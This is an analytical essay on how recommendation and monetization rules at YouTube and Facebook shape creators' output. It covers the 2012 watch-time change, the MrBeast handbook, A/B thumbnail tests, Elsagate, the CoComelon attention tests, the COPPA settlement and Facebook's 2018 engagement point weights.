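The most notorious users of the system were the "reply girls", about a dozen young women, plus some automated accounts, who posted video replies to popular videos. According to Eördögh's *YouTube’s traffic still affected by the Reply Girls*, the women wore low-cut tops, said very little, and tagged their replies so that they appeared in the list of related videos beside the popular one. Sources put their earnings at between a few thousand dollars and $10,000 a month. Many viewers clicked dislike once they realized what they were watching, but this reportedly helped the videos, because YouTube counted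 a dislike as engagement, much like a comment.

Those thumbnails would have drawn some clicks anywhere, but the women could earn a living from them only because YouTube kept placing them next to videos that millions of people were already watching.

### The change to watch time

In mid-March 2012 YouTube changed its suggestions to favour videos that people kept watching over videos they clicked on and left. Views across the site fell by about 20% in a day. Creators couldn't have remade their channels that quickly, so this first drop shows how the new ranking affected existing videos.

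The effects on individual creators were uneven. Alejandra Gaitan, the best-known reply girl, told Eördögh two weeks later that replies that used to stay in the sidebar for a day or two now lasted one to five hours. She had been getting hundreds of thousands of views and now rarely reached 1,000. Kaleb Nation, who had nothing to do with replies, reported losing at least 15% of his traffic, while Joe Penna gained 15% for no clear reason. These changes all reflect selection among creators, since two weeks left little time for other effects.

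Goodrow also remembers a phone call from someone who had quit a job to make videos (misleading ones, in Goodrow's view) and could no longer pay the mortgage. It's only an anecdote, but it shows how far creators had adapted, with at least one person changing careers to suit a ranking rule that YouTube could quickly withdraw.

Eördögh presents the change as a response to the reply girls. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that it was broader and that work on it had begun the year before. Asked if the algorithm could defeat cleavage, he said users were doing that themselves by not watching to the end. But those users had also clicked on the videos, and YouTube chose whether to count the clicks or the watching. It also had a commercial reason to prefer watching, because longer viewing leaves more room for advertisements.

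Sources disagree about whether total watch time rose or fell. YouTube told creators that September that it had risen immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that both total time on the site and views had fallen, although the average viewing per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Business Insider also reported a rise in the average, but from one minute to four in a year, which is hard to reconcile with Softpedia's figures.

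YouTube extended the new approach to search results later in 2012. It also began letting many more creators upload their own thumbnails, after testing how these affected watch time. YouTube (2012) warned that videos with misleading thumbnails do badly on watch time and would become less prominent. So creators got far more freedom to vary their thumbnails just as misleading ones became less useful to them. According to the journalist Mark Bergen, quoted by NAB Amplify, clickbait soon went away, and gaming, beauty and vlogging grew into huge categories. But YouTube was still warning creators about clickbait in 2024, so "went away" seems too strong.

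Within six months, some creators had responded to the new system by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others by lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube said that neither would work by itself, because it looked at how much a video added to a whole viewing session, and it advised creators to avoid "questionable optimization strategies". Many ignored the advice. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* later reported that several were lengthening their uploads, and one network executive put the ideal length at 10 to 16 minutes.

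Watch time has a weakness too, because it counts viewing that people later regret. Goodrow admitted on YouTube's blog in 2021 that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommender had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts how everyone else would answer, and engineers hold back some real answers to check its predictions. This must catch much of the viewing people regret, but it misses cases where someone rates a series highly and still regrets staying up until one in the morning to watch it.

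### What the MrBeast handbook measures

As of 2024, Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, ran the most subscribed channel on YouTube. That year another YouTuber, Rosanna Pansino, posted a leaked 36-page guide for new employees of his production company. Passionfruit's *‘How to Succeed at MrBeast Production’ Handbook Leaked* (2024) reports that the guide seems to date from 2022. Two former producers confirmed anonymously that it was real, and a company spokesperson declined to comment. Donaldson may have changed his mind about parts of it since it was written.

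*How to succeed in MrBeast production (leaked PDF)* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's handbook, in which the main goal is "to make the best YOUTUBE videos possible" rather than the funniest, best looking or best produced ones. Donaldson also wants employees to think hard before spending over $10,000 on anything the camera won't show.

Tubefilter's *MrBeast’s leaked production guide* (2024) picks out three statistics that the handbook refers to. One is click-through rate. Another is average view duration, the number of minutes that people who click stay on average. The last is average view percentage, which is the same time as a share of the video's length. They fit together in a simple formula:

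watch time per showing = click-through rate × average view percentage × length

Suppose a 20-minute video has a click-through rate of 5%, and viewers watch half of it on average. It gets 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes of watch time per showing. If the creator stretches it to 24 minutes and viewers watch only 45%, the average view duration rises from 10 minutes to 10.8, and the watch time per showing rises to 0.54. The longer video does better by duration even though viewers watch a smaller percentage of it. This is why some creators in 2012 could conclude that they should cut their videos and others that they should pad them. A creator who tracks all three numbers can at least see the tradeoff.

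Work on a MrBeast video starts with the title and thumbnail. The handbook contrasts "I Spent 50 Hours In My Front Yard" with "I Spent 50 Hours In Ketchup". The second would take about as much time and effort, but Donaldson estimates that it is easily 100 times more viral. The video then has to match what the title and thumbnail led viewers to expect, because those who feel let down will leave.

Most viewers who leave a video do so in the first minute, which the handbook calls the most important. It treats losing 21 million of 60 million viewers there, or 35%, as a reasonably good result. If the 39 million who remain watch for another nine minutes on average, keeping one million more people past the first minute could add as many as nine million minutes of viewing, while keeping one million more through the final minute would add at most one million. The people at risk of leaving early are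 probably less interested than the rest, so the real gain would be smaller, but still large.

The first minute therefore has to show viewers that they will get what they clicked for. The handbook sets separate goals for minutes one to three, three to six, and six to the end. It also calls for moments that no other channel could afford. In a video about a man living inside a circle in a field for 100 days, a crane brings in his house 30 seconds in, although having it there from the start would have been easier.

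Much of this is showmanship, and viewers get what they clicked for. The company's instruction to build sponsors' messages into the story is less innocent, because viewers can't easily skip them without losing the thread. Those minutes count as watch time like any others, though viewers would presumably prefer the story without the messages.

### YouTube's own test

Creators outside such companies now have a testing tool from YouTube itself, which began rolling out for thumbnails in June 2024. According to PPC Land, YouTube added titles on December 9, 2025. A test goes like this:

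1. The creator opens a long video in YouTube Studio on a computer and chooses to test the title, the thumbnail or both.
2. The creator uploads up to three versions.
3. YouTube splits viewers at random into groups of about equal size, and the groups see the different versions over the same period. Each account always gets the same version. YouTube may set aside a small control group that sees only the default.
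4. YouTube compares how much watch time each version produced. The test ends when one is clearly ahead or after two weeks.
5. If there is a winner, everyone sees it from then on. Otherwise the version that the creator uploaded first becomes the default, and the creator can still overrule the result.

YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* says it is normal for a test not to produce a winner. Small channels often lack the thousands of viewers a test needs. The page also warns that other companies' tools may give different results, since many show the versions one after another and often measure only clicks.

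An invented test for the woodworker's new video shows what difference this makes. Each thumbnail goes to 10,000 people.

| Thumbnail (invented) | Click-through rate | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Share of watch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion that isn't in the video | 6% | 2.0 | 1,200 | 24% |
| The finished table | 4% | 5.0 | 2,000 | 40% |
| The table with a leg missing | 5% | 3.6 | 1,800 | 36% |

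The explosion thumbnail gets the most clicks but the least watch time. In a column on the tool, YouTube's Rene Ritchie explains that it uses watch time because people have to click to watch, so the measure already includes the click-through rate. When a thumbnail overpromises, shorter viewing offsets the extra clicks.

A misleading thumbnail can still win on watch time, though. The explosion failed here because it put off some of the 400 people who would have enjoyed a video about a table. Suppose it had kept all 400, watching for five minutes each as before, and had also drawn in 400 others who left in disappointment after one minute. The explosion would then have 2,400 minutes against 2,000 for the honest picture. Total watch time includes the minutes of disappointed viewers, and nothing is subtracted for their disappointment.

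YouTube's ranking has some protection against this because it can compare the video with others that might do better in the same spot, and because it includes satisfaction surveys. The test compares a video only with itself, and the help page doesn't list surveys as a factor in choosing the winner. Because the test measures time spent, it also rewards a thumbnail that advertises something the video shows only at the end.

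The tool also doesn't test the first minute of a video. A creator can try three thumbnails on the same video, but to compare two openings, they have to guess from the results of different videos or from where viewers stopped watching.

### How techniques spread

People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to company figures reported in *YouTube baut die Plattform um* (Hesse, 2026). Hardly any of those uploaders can have learned their craft from experiments. Most learn from each other, and Tubefilter says that creators have copied Donaldson's strategies so often that the strategies now feel like sacred tenets of the job.

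The measurements spread along with the methods. ViewStats, an analytics service that Donaldson launched, prioritizes the same three statistics as the handbook, so someone who has never read the handbook can still start improving them.

Consultants also spread techniques. The handbook calls consultants "cheat codes", though it mainly means practical help, such as phoning whoever made the previous world's largest slice of cake. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) studies self-styled experts who build careers by selling creators theories about how YouTube decides what to show. YouTube now offers its own advice through Ask Studio, an AI chat tool it describes as a creative partner (YouTube, 2025).

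Creators also share theories and strategies about recommender systems for free. In *Managing visibility on YouTube through algorithmic gossip*, Bishop (2019) calls these ideas "algorithmic gossip". Creators work them out together and act on them in the hope of steadier income and more visibility. In Bishop's study, the gossip changed what creators made by encouraging frequent uploads and feminine beauty content. Bishop thinks researchers should take it seriously because it can reveal how an algorithm works as well as what creators believe about it.

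Sensible advice about the algorithm can also be slightly wrong. Tubefilter's *WTF Is Watch Time?!* (2016) argued that creators can't directly change watch time, because it is the product of two other numbers, and that average view duration is the most important statistic. The article quoted YouTube's 2012 explanation in support, but that explanation said YouTube was optimizing for the length of the whole session, including whatever people watched next. A creator who followed the article would have worked on something that mattered but overlooked part of what YouTube said it was optimizing for.

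With so little information, people look for broader explanations. *Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility*, an ethnography of professional and aspiring YouTubers, found that they variously saw "The Algorithm" as an omnipotent God or a black box to be opened.

Even a correct theory stops working if enough creators follow it. Ritchie's example is that orange thumbnails can stand out until everyone uses orange, and then purple might. A creator can learn from a test that orange won last month, but other creators may have run the same test and switched to orange too.

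### Luck within one channel

On YouTube, as on TikTok, a few videos bring in most of an account's views. The top fifth bring in 73%, according to the 2022 study that Narayanan cites. For a channel with 20 videos, that means the four most popular average about 11 times as many views as the other sixteen. Some of the difference is surely due to quality, but a lot of it is due to chance, and a creator can't separate the two from a dashboard.

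Narayanan describes a 2016 attempt to predict how often people would retweet a tweet. The best model explained no more than half of the variation, and it did barely better than a model that used only information about who had posted the tweet. So among one person's posts, content barely helped the researchers predict reach. The study covered only Twitter, and newer methods might do better, but the result should worry anyone who studies their own hits for clues.

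Suppose a creator tries ten tricks, each on a random quarter of the channel's videos, and none has any effect. The chance that at least one appears in the channel's biggest hit is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. On average, the hit will contain 2.5 of them. The creator will probably credit one of them for the hit, and others will copy it.

The creator then draws a second false lesson from the next video. A typical account's top video has 40 times the views of its median one. If only luck separates the videos, the one after such a hit has an even chance of getting a fortieth of its views or fewer, and whatever the creator changed in between will look like a terrible mistake. Likewise, almost any change made after a flop will look like an improvement.

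In *Going viral*, Kucharski describes seeing the data behind one such hit, a talk for the Royal Institution, a science organization in London. The talk drew around a hundred views a day for its first few months. Then within days it got more views than in its whole first year, and it eventually passed 3.5 million. The jump came from YouTube featuring the talk, rather than from something in it that made people share it.

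### The ten-minute advertising rule

Creators clearly believe that they respond to YouTube's rules, but their word alone doesn't show that a rule caused a change. The best evidence comes from a rule about advertising breaks. YouTube used to allow only one in a video shorter than ten minutes, and as many as the creator liked in a longer one. Few creators seem to have known this until November 2015, when YouTube launched a tool for placing breaks, which made the rule obvious.

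Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used that moment to study what creators do when they can show more ads. The data cover more than a million videos by over 15,000 German YouTubers. Kerkhof compared creators who went on to make more videos of ten minutes or longer with creators who didn't, before and after the tool arrived.

A simple comparison could mislead, because an interest in money might lead some creators both to lengthen their videos and to change their subjects. So Kerkhof used the typical length of each creator's videos before November 2015 to predict who would lengthen them. Someone who already made nine-minute videos could reach ten much more easily than someone who made three-minute videos. The creators in the sample probably hadn't known about the rule, so they wouldn't have chosen those earlier lengths because of it. The method still assumes that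 the nine-minute creators weren't about to change subjects anyway.

With more advertising money available, creators became less likely to make mainstream content, meaning the type that attracts the most views. The probability fell by about 20 percentage points, roughly half its starting level. In the 2021 version of the paper, Kerkhof attributes the change mostly to creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who could earn enough to make the effort worthwhile.

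Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers accept advertisements in exchange for videos. If a channel reviews the same phones as everyone else and adds three more ad breaks, its viewers can switch to a rival, whereas a channel about restoring 1970s synthesizers is harder to replace. Consistent with this, creators also moved away from subjects that many others covered, and their audiences became more stable.

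Sun and Zhu (2013) had earlier found the reverse on a large Chinese platform, where bloggers moved towards mainstream subjects once they could share in advertising revenue. Kerkhof points out that the advertisements there were unobtrusive, so readers had no particular reason to avoid them. Whether payment makes creators more or less alike seems to depend on such details. Both studies are about subject matter, and a channel that moves into a niche can still use the same startled face in its thumbnails as other channels.

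Videos with more ad breaks got more views but relatively fewer likes. This could mean that creators had found ways to attract viewers who ended up less satisfied, or only that the breaks annoyed them. In either case, a creator judging by views would have thought the videos were doing well.

Srinivasan (2023) assumes that people value attention for its own sake. If so, a platform that shifts attention from one kind of post to another changes what people have reason to make, even when nobody is paid.

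### Changes in 2026

YouTube's page design, like its ranking, affects how creators and algorithms discover what captures attention. In Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Says Bigger Thumbnails Drove More Long-Form Views*, YouTube's Todd Beaupré defends a desktop homepage with fewer, larger thumbnails. Creators had feared it would hurt long videos, but Beaupré says it increased engagement with them because people who face too many choices sometimes pick nothing. The interview gave no figures, and an average for the whole homepage doesn't show which creators gained. With fewer places on the screen, a good thumbnail should be worth more to creators who get a place, while the others should get nothing from theirs.

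Moon (2026), in *YouTube adds new tools to make creating thumbnails easier*, reported in July that YouTube was making custom thumbnails easier to add to both short and long videos. Members of its Partner Program can now upload their own thumbnails for Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, although the A/B test still doesn't cover Shorts.

*YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports an October change to how YouTube ranks Shorts, which will reduce the reach of videos that people re-upload from other creators without adding anything. Channels that mostly post such videos will probably get less distribution. The change protects the original creators and so gives people more reason to try something new. But it applies to copied videos, and creators mostly copy ideas. Someone who refilms a successful hook shot for shot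 has still made an original video under this rule. Much mass-produced AI video may also count as original.

Another change that month let viewers say what they want before they see any thumbnails. Sharma (2026) explains in *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed* that users can describe a topic, a type of video or a mood in words and save the result as a feed. They can keep three feeds for free, or eight with a paid subscription. A written request is closer to a considered choice than a click is. Creators will still compete for attention within each feed, and most people may never set one up.

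*YouTube's latest mobile redesign lets you like videos without opening them* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a home feed with edge-to-edge thumbnails, more frequent rows of Shorts, and a like button under each video. It reports that users complained the feed was cluttered. YouTube has long used likes as a sign that people were satisfied with what they watched. If it counts these new likes in the same way, it could treat someone as satisfied with a video when they liked the thumbnail and never watched it.

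## Children's videos on YouTube

Children's videos show what creators and a ranking system produce when viewers have little defence against content that merely holds their attention. Adults can read a title sceptically, leave a bad video, say in a survey that they regret watching it, and learn to distrust a kind of headline that has fooled them before, but a two-year-old can do hardly any of this.

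The idea of an audience weakness is also hard to apply to children's videos, because it depends on what viewers would choose on reflection. A toddler can't reflect in that way, so someone else, usually a parent, has to judge for them. But parents are part of the audience too. They often pick the first video and then leave the child with whatever YouTube plays next, so a video can do well if it briefly reassures the parent and then holds the child's attention for an hour.

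### Elsagate

In 2016 and 2017, journalists and parents noticed many YouTube videos in which familiar characters did things no licensed cartoon would show. Spider-Man injected Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, with brightly coloured liquid. A dentist painfully pulled out a counterfeit Peppa Pig's teeth. The videos' titles included phrases such as "learn colors" and "nursery rhymes", and their thumbnails often looked innocent. Some of the videos appeared in the children's app YouTube Kids. People online called the controversy Elsagate.

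The live-action videos needed little more than a few Halloween costumes. One of the best-known channels, Webs and Tiaras, opened in March 2016. Its videos had music but no dialogue, so children anywhere could follow them. By June there were several nearly identical channels.

In November 2017 YouTube said it had closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos and taken advertising off nearly 2 million. The clean-up covered much more than Elsagate videos. Similar videos, now with characters from Minecraft and horror games, still appeared on the main site in 2021 and 2022.

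### Whether anyone intended it

The writer and artist James Bridle argued in *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017) that these videos could have come about without anyone wanting them to exist. A format becomes popular, such as opening chocolate eggs with toys inside. Other producers make thousands of versions and put the format's name in their titles alongside other popular phrases, so that their videos appear in searches and autoplay after others. Eventually they combine the contents of popular formats as well as the names.

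Bridle counted at least 17 million versions of one nursery song, "Finger Family". In one of them, characters from *Aladdin* swap heads while a girl from a different film cries whenever a head doesn't match its body. Each element probably began as something harmless that made children laugh. Bridle compares the video to T-shirts offered online with the slogan "Keep Calm and Hit Her". The sellers' software had filled in the slogan from an unchecked list of words, and no one noticed the result.

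Some of the videos were clearly jokes meant to offend. But O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) quotes Bridle arguing that trolling can't account for the volume of grotesque material.

This is hard to check with the producers because so few of them can be found. CARU's *The Mystery Behind Children’s YouTube Videos* (2019) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's attempt to contact the ten most popular children's channels, which were ordinary successful channels, not Elsagate ones. One was willing to talk, two declined, and the other seven didn't reply or couldn't be traced. According to La República's *Kids Love These YouTube Channels. Who Creates Them Is a Mystery* (2019), YouTube did not require creators to identify themselves.

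People made the Elsagate videos whose producers reporters were able to trace. Reporters traced one channel of counterfeit cartoons to a business in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said about 100 people worked on the videos. Webs and Tiaras came from Canada, and reporters traced a linked channel to a group near Quebec City whose actors were under contract. Somebody there had to think of each scene, buy the costumes and watch the result. The comparison with a T-shirt nobody had looked at therefore fits these videos poorly, though it suits the mass-produced animations better.

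Still, the teams could have planned a scene without meaning to frighten anyone. Nothing known about them suggests that they wanted more than views and the income that came with them. Bridle's argument therefore holds up better for the genre, which nobody planned, than for the individual video. Exploitation doesn't require intent, but the people filming an injection knew what they were filming. Bridle's *How Peppa Pig became a video nightmare for children* later described such performers as acting out the "insane demands" of YouTube's recommendation algorithms. This overstates the algorithms' role, since they rewarded views but didn't specify that a scene should include a syringe.

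### How often recommendations led to disturbing videos

Children's channels can depend heavily on recommendations. Two of them told Motherboard, a technology site, that they got 86% and 55% of their views that way, according to VideoNuze.

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, tried to measure where YouTube's recommendations lead. They searched for videos using phrases from a Reddit forum about Elsagate and from another that listed ordinary cartoons. They added random and popular videos to the results, then followed recommendations up to three steps out, which brought in about 845,000 more.

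Three people then labelled each video in a sample, leaving 4,797 on which at least two of them agreed. Of these, 929 counted as disturbing, meaning they were aimed at children aged one to five but contained such things as sexual hints, frightening scenes or children hitting each other. Agreement among the labellers was only moderate (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the category is not sharply defined.

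The researchers used the labels to train a classifier on videos' titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics such as likes. It sorted videos into four categories with 64% accuracy. When the researchers merged these into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3%. The two-category classifier marked about 1.1% of the Elsagate-related videos as inappropriate, and about 0.4% of the other children's videos.

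Finally, they simulated a toddler browsing YouTube with a program that searched for a phrase, picked one of the top ten results at random, then picked one of that video's recommendations at random, and continued for ten steps. The program did this 100 times for each phrase. When the phrases came from Elsagate titles with the inappropriate words removed, 3.5% of the runs reached at least one inappropriate video, compared with 1.3% when the phrases came from ordinary cartoons.

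Most of these videos appeared at the first step, and fewer appeared as the walks went on. So the simulation doesn't support the idea that a child moves gradually from Peppa Pig to something horrible. The bad videos were close to the good ones from the start, probably because they used the same characters, tags and kinds of thumbnail.

Papadamou and colleagues call young children "likely" to encounter such videos. That is a strong word for a 3.5% chance on one walk, but it is more reasonable over many walks. If a child took one such walk every day for 30 days, and each walk were independent, the chance of at least one inappropriate video would be about 32% at a rate of 1.3% per walk (1 − 0.987³⁰) and 66% at 3.5%. Real toddlers rewatch the same favourites, so their risk could be quite different.

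The measured rates may also be much too low. The researchers checked all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the walks, and 84.6% were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that it had passed, and 1.6% were disturbing. If that sample was typical, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos and caught fewer than 300. This estimate is based on only about five disturbing videos in the sample, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more, but even half as many missed videos would raise the rates considerably.

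YouTube was slow to act on videos that people could recognize as disturbing. By May 2019, 20.5% of the videos labelled disturbing had gone offline, compared with 9.65% of those labelled suitable. The disturbing videos had been uploaded an average of 942 days before then.

Among the Elsagate-related videos, the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones, which complicates the story that creators had discovered an appetite for horror. Perhaps the characters attracted the children and the disturbing scenes added nothing. In that case, the scenes survived because they were cheap to make and did well enough, and no one weeded them out. But this only compares finished videos, and YouTube may already have removed some of the most watched.

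### Testing episodes on toddlers

Moonbug Entertainment is the London company behind the cartoon *CoComelon*, which viewers watched for 33 billion minutes in 2021, according to figures *Time* reported in 2022. Moonbug released a new episode on YouTube every Monday to an audience made up largely of children between one and three years old. Within days, a data team had worked out which characters, songs and storylines had held their attention, and the writers then used more of them. Richard Hickey, Moonbug's head of creative, said the audience on YouTube "literally tells you whether they want to watch something or not".

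The company also tested episodes outside YouTube. MDLinx's *This top 10 kid’s show actually hurts development* describes a test that the New York Times had reported. A child watched an episode while a smaller screen beside it, called the Distractatron, played dull everyday scenes of about 20 seconds each. Researchers noted when the child looked at the smaller screen instead.

With this test, a studio can find the weak moments in an episode without a ranking system. An Upworthy editor learned which headline got more clicks, and a YouTube creator can see roughly when viewers leave, but the Distractatron detects lapses in attention even when the child keeps watching. It doesn't measure whether the child is learning anything or whether looking away would be better for the child.

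Moonbug and the anonymous producers were both looking for whatever held toddlers' attention, yet Moonbug's cartoons had bright colours, kind characters and no conflict. This was probably in part because Moonbug had a reputation to protect and toys to sell, so it needed parents to trust it. Time describes a meeting about an episode in which a boy dismissed a pacifier as "for babies". The staff changed the line because babies watch the show, a problem that a test of attention would not have caught.

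However, a video can please parents by seeming educational even if it doesn't teach their children much. The paediatrician Dimitri Christakis told *Time* that *CoComelon* seemed designed to make parents think it was educational, by highlighting words on screen that its viewers are too young to use.

In June 2026 Moonbug tried to answer such criticism by publishing a set of learning principles developed with a research centre at UCLA (Moonbug, 2026). According to *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026), the principles for writers include cutting distractions and side plots when characters are dealing with real-life situations. The centre's director, Yalda Uhls, said its review had found no published evidence that video can be addictive for preschoolers. The review found that preschoolers learn less from videos with frequent cuts, but that the cuts do not damage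 their attention spans. Uhls also said several episodes had shown unsafe behaviour.

Moonbug commissioned this work, and a lack of evidence of lasting harm is not very reassuring if few people have looked for it. Lasting harm was also at issue in a Los Angeles trial about a user who began watching YouTube at six.

### When the advertising money fell

In September 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle a case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused YouTube of collecting data on children without their parents' consent. Since January 2020, creators have had to declare which of their videos are made for children, and YouTube has shown no personalized advertising on those videos. On these videos it also switched off features that help creators keep an audience, such as notifications to subscribers.

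In Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids*, the campaign group behind one complaint says it targeted YouTube and Google, not individual channels, because it held the platform responsible. But PBS reported that much of the new responsibility fell on creators. The FTC warned that creators could face penalties of up to $42,530 for each video they failed to label.

The change also cut their pay. YouTube doesn't publish its advertising prices, but some channels that turned off personalized ads as a trial lost 60 to 90% of their advertising revenue. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, used the settlement to study how creators responded. (The title refers to COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.) They followed 5,066 large American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Of these, 697 had made only children's videos, 597 had made some, and the rest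 had made none. The comparison works like this:

effect = (change on children's channels) − (change on channels with no children's videos)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. It is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. The pandemic may have broken that assumption by putting more small children in front of screens, which would make the measured losses too small.

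The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that children's channels released 18% fewer videos and got 20% fewer views. The share of original content fell by 9%, and the share of videos with captions written by a person fell by 28%. Viewers' ratings fell by 9%. Johnson and colleagues measured originality by checking each transcript for passages the channel had used before, as happens when it reuses old songs in a compilation.

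In 2020, 17.5% of the children's channels released no videos, compared with 5.1% of the channels that had never made children's videos. Creators who had made both children's and other videos could drop children's videos without quitting, and 36% of them did. Small channels cut their output most, by about 24% in the smallest quarter of channels compared with 11% in the largest.

Output still fell much less than advertising prices probably did. Johnson and colleagues suggest that some creators had other income, from merchandise, sponsors or YouTube Kids, which had never used personalized ads. Repeating old material also let channels keep up their schedules for less money.

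Money may not explain all of this, because the settlement changed advertising and the features for reaching viewers at the same time, and Johnson and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. The ranking may have changed too. In the 2024 version of their paper, they say YouTube also rebuilt search and recommendations for children's videos to exclude personal data. In the abstract of the published version, they say only that YouTube "limited" personalization, and they mention notifications and playlists.

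Creators began cutting back between September and December 2019, before YouTube had changed either the ads or the features, so they must have been acting on what they expected to earn. Many also moved towards videos for older viewers, which still carried personalized ads. The loss of views seems to have had a different cause, because the largest quarter of children's channels had no significant loss while smaller ones lost a lot, as one would expect if viewers were finding the smaller channels harder to discover.

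The German YouTubers in Kerkhof's study changed their subjects when they could earn more from advertising, and these American channels changed theirs when they earned less. So pay affects what creators make, even apart from how YouTube ranks it. But cutting pay is a crude remedy for bad children's videos, because advertising also funds the good ones. Johnson and colleagues didn't measure disturbing content, and their sample of large American channels would have missed most of the anonymous producers. Those producers may have been more likely to survive the cut, since a team with stock animations and a list of keywords can get by on ad rates too low to pay a writer. AI-generated video has since lowered their costs further.

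## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed how its News Feed ranked posts, and over the next year or so publishers and political parties told the company how they had responded. Creators rarely explain themselves to a platform so openly. But some of these publishers and parties had lost traffic, and others were posting things they weren't proud of, so they had reasons to blame Facebook. Their accounts therefore need checking against what they posted.

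Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the feed would now encourage people to interact with friends and family, a goal the company called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Research suggested that such interaction was better for people than passively watching videos or reading articles. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of the change.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on leaked company documents, describes a second motive, which was Facebook's fear that users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Facebook's data scientists never worked out what caused the decline, but they thought the amount of professionally made content was probably part of the problem.

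### What each response was worth

Facebook gave points to each kind of response:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ranked posts by the points it expected them to earn, so a post that was likely to start a discussion could rank above one that many more people would like.

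Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see each of two posts. In one, somebody shows off a bicycle they restored, and in the other, somebody accuses the mayor of lying.

| Responses (invented) | Bicycle | Mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 4 "love" | 20 "angry" |
| Reshares without text | 1 | 6 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 15 |
| Total responses | 107 | 61 |
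| Points | 185 | 600 |

The bicycle post gets 100 + 20 + 5 + 60 = 185 points, and the mayor post gets 20 + 100 + 30 + 450 = 600. The accusation scores more than three times as much from only slightly more than half as many responses. Three-quarters of its points come from comments, which count the same whether people agree with the post, denounce it or insult each other.

Facebook also ranked posts higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share them. Its researchers later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

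Creators had to work out most of how the ranking worked for themselves. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook told a news site in 2017 that emoji reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. People still found ways to exploit the ranking. Until 2020, a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes.

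Facebook tried to limit the spread of harmful posts by cutting their scores, often in half. But in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as high as a billion, so halving those scores made no practical difference.

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. Tests in August 2018 found that people were spending less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but that the fall in comments had slowed and daily use had mostly improved. People also found posts shared by close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse.

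### What publishers and parties said

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive content was going viral and that this gave publishers a reason to make more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted all the comments as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

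BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Peretti cited his own company's success as an example of the problem, which makes the email more credible than an ordinary complaint about lost traffic.

In an internal report in April 2019, Facebook researchers described similar accounts from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but ultimately "you use what works".

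According to a passage quoted in CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more*, parties felt the change had "forced them to skew negative" and was leading them into more extreme policy positions. If they were right, Facebook's ranking affected the parties' positions as well as their advertising. But the report named neither the parties nor the policies, so outsiders can't check the claim.

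Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over the 15 months after clashes about Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before Facebook changed its ranking, and the clashes themselves gave people reason to be angry.

### Checking the story in Poland

In 2021, The Washington Post published an analysis of major Polish parties' posts, using results from Dominik Batorski, a founder of the social media analytics firm Sotrender. Negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts seems to have done well before. So the parties appear to have had a new reason to attack each other.

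But the two largest parties don't seem to have responded as the testimony would suggest. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, three years before the ranking change. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

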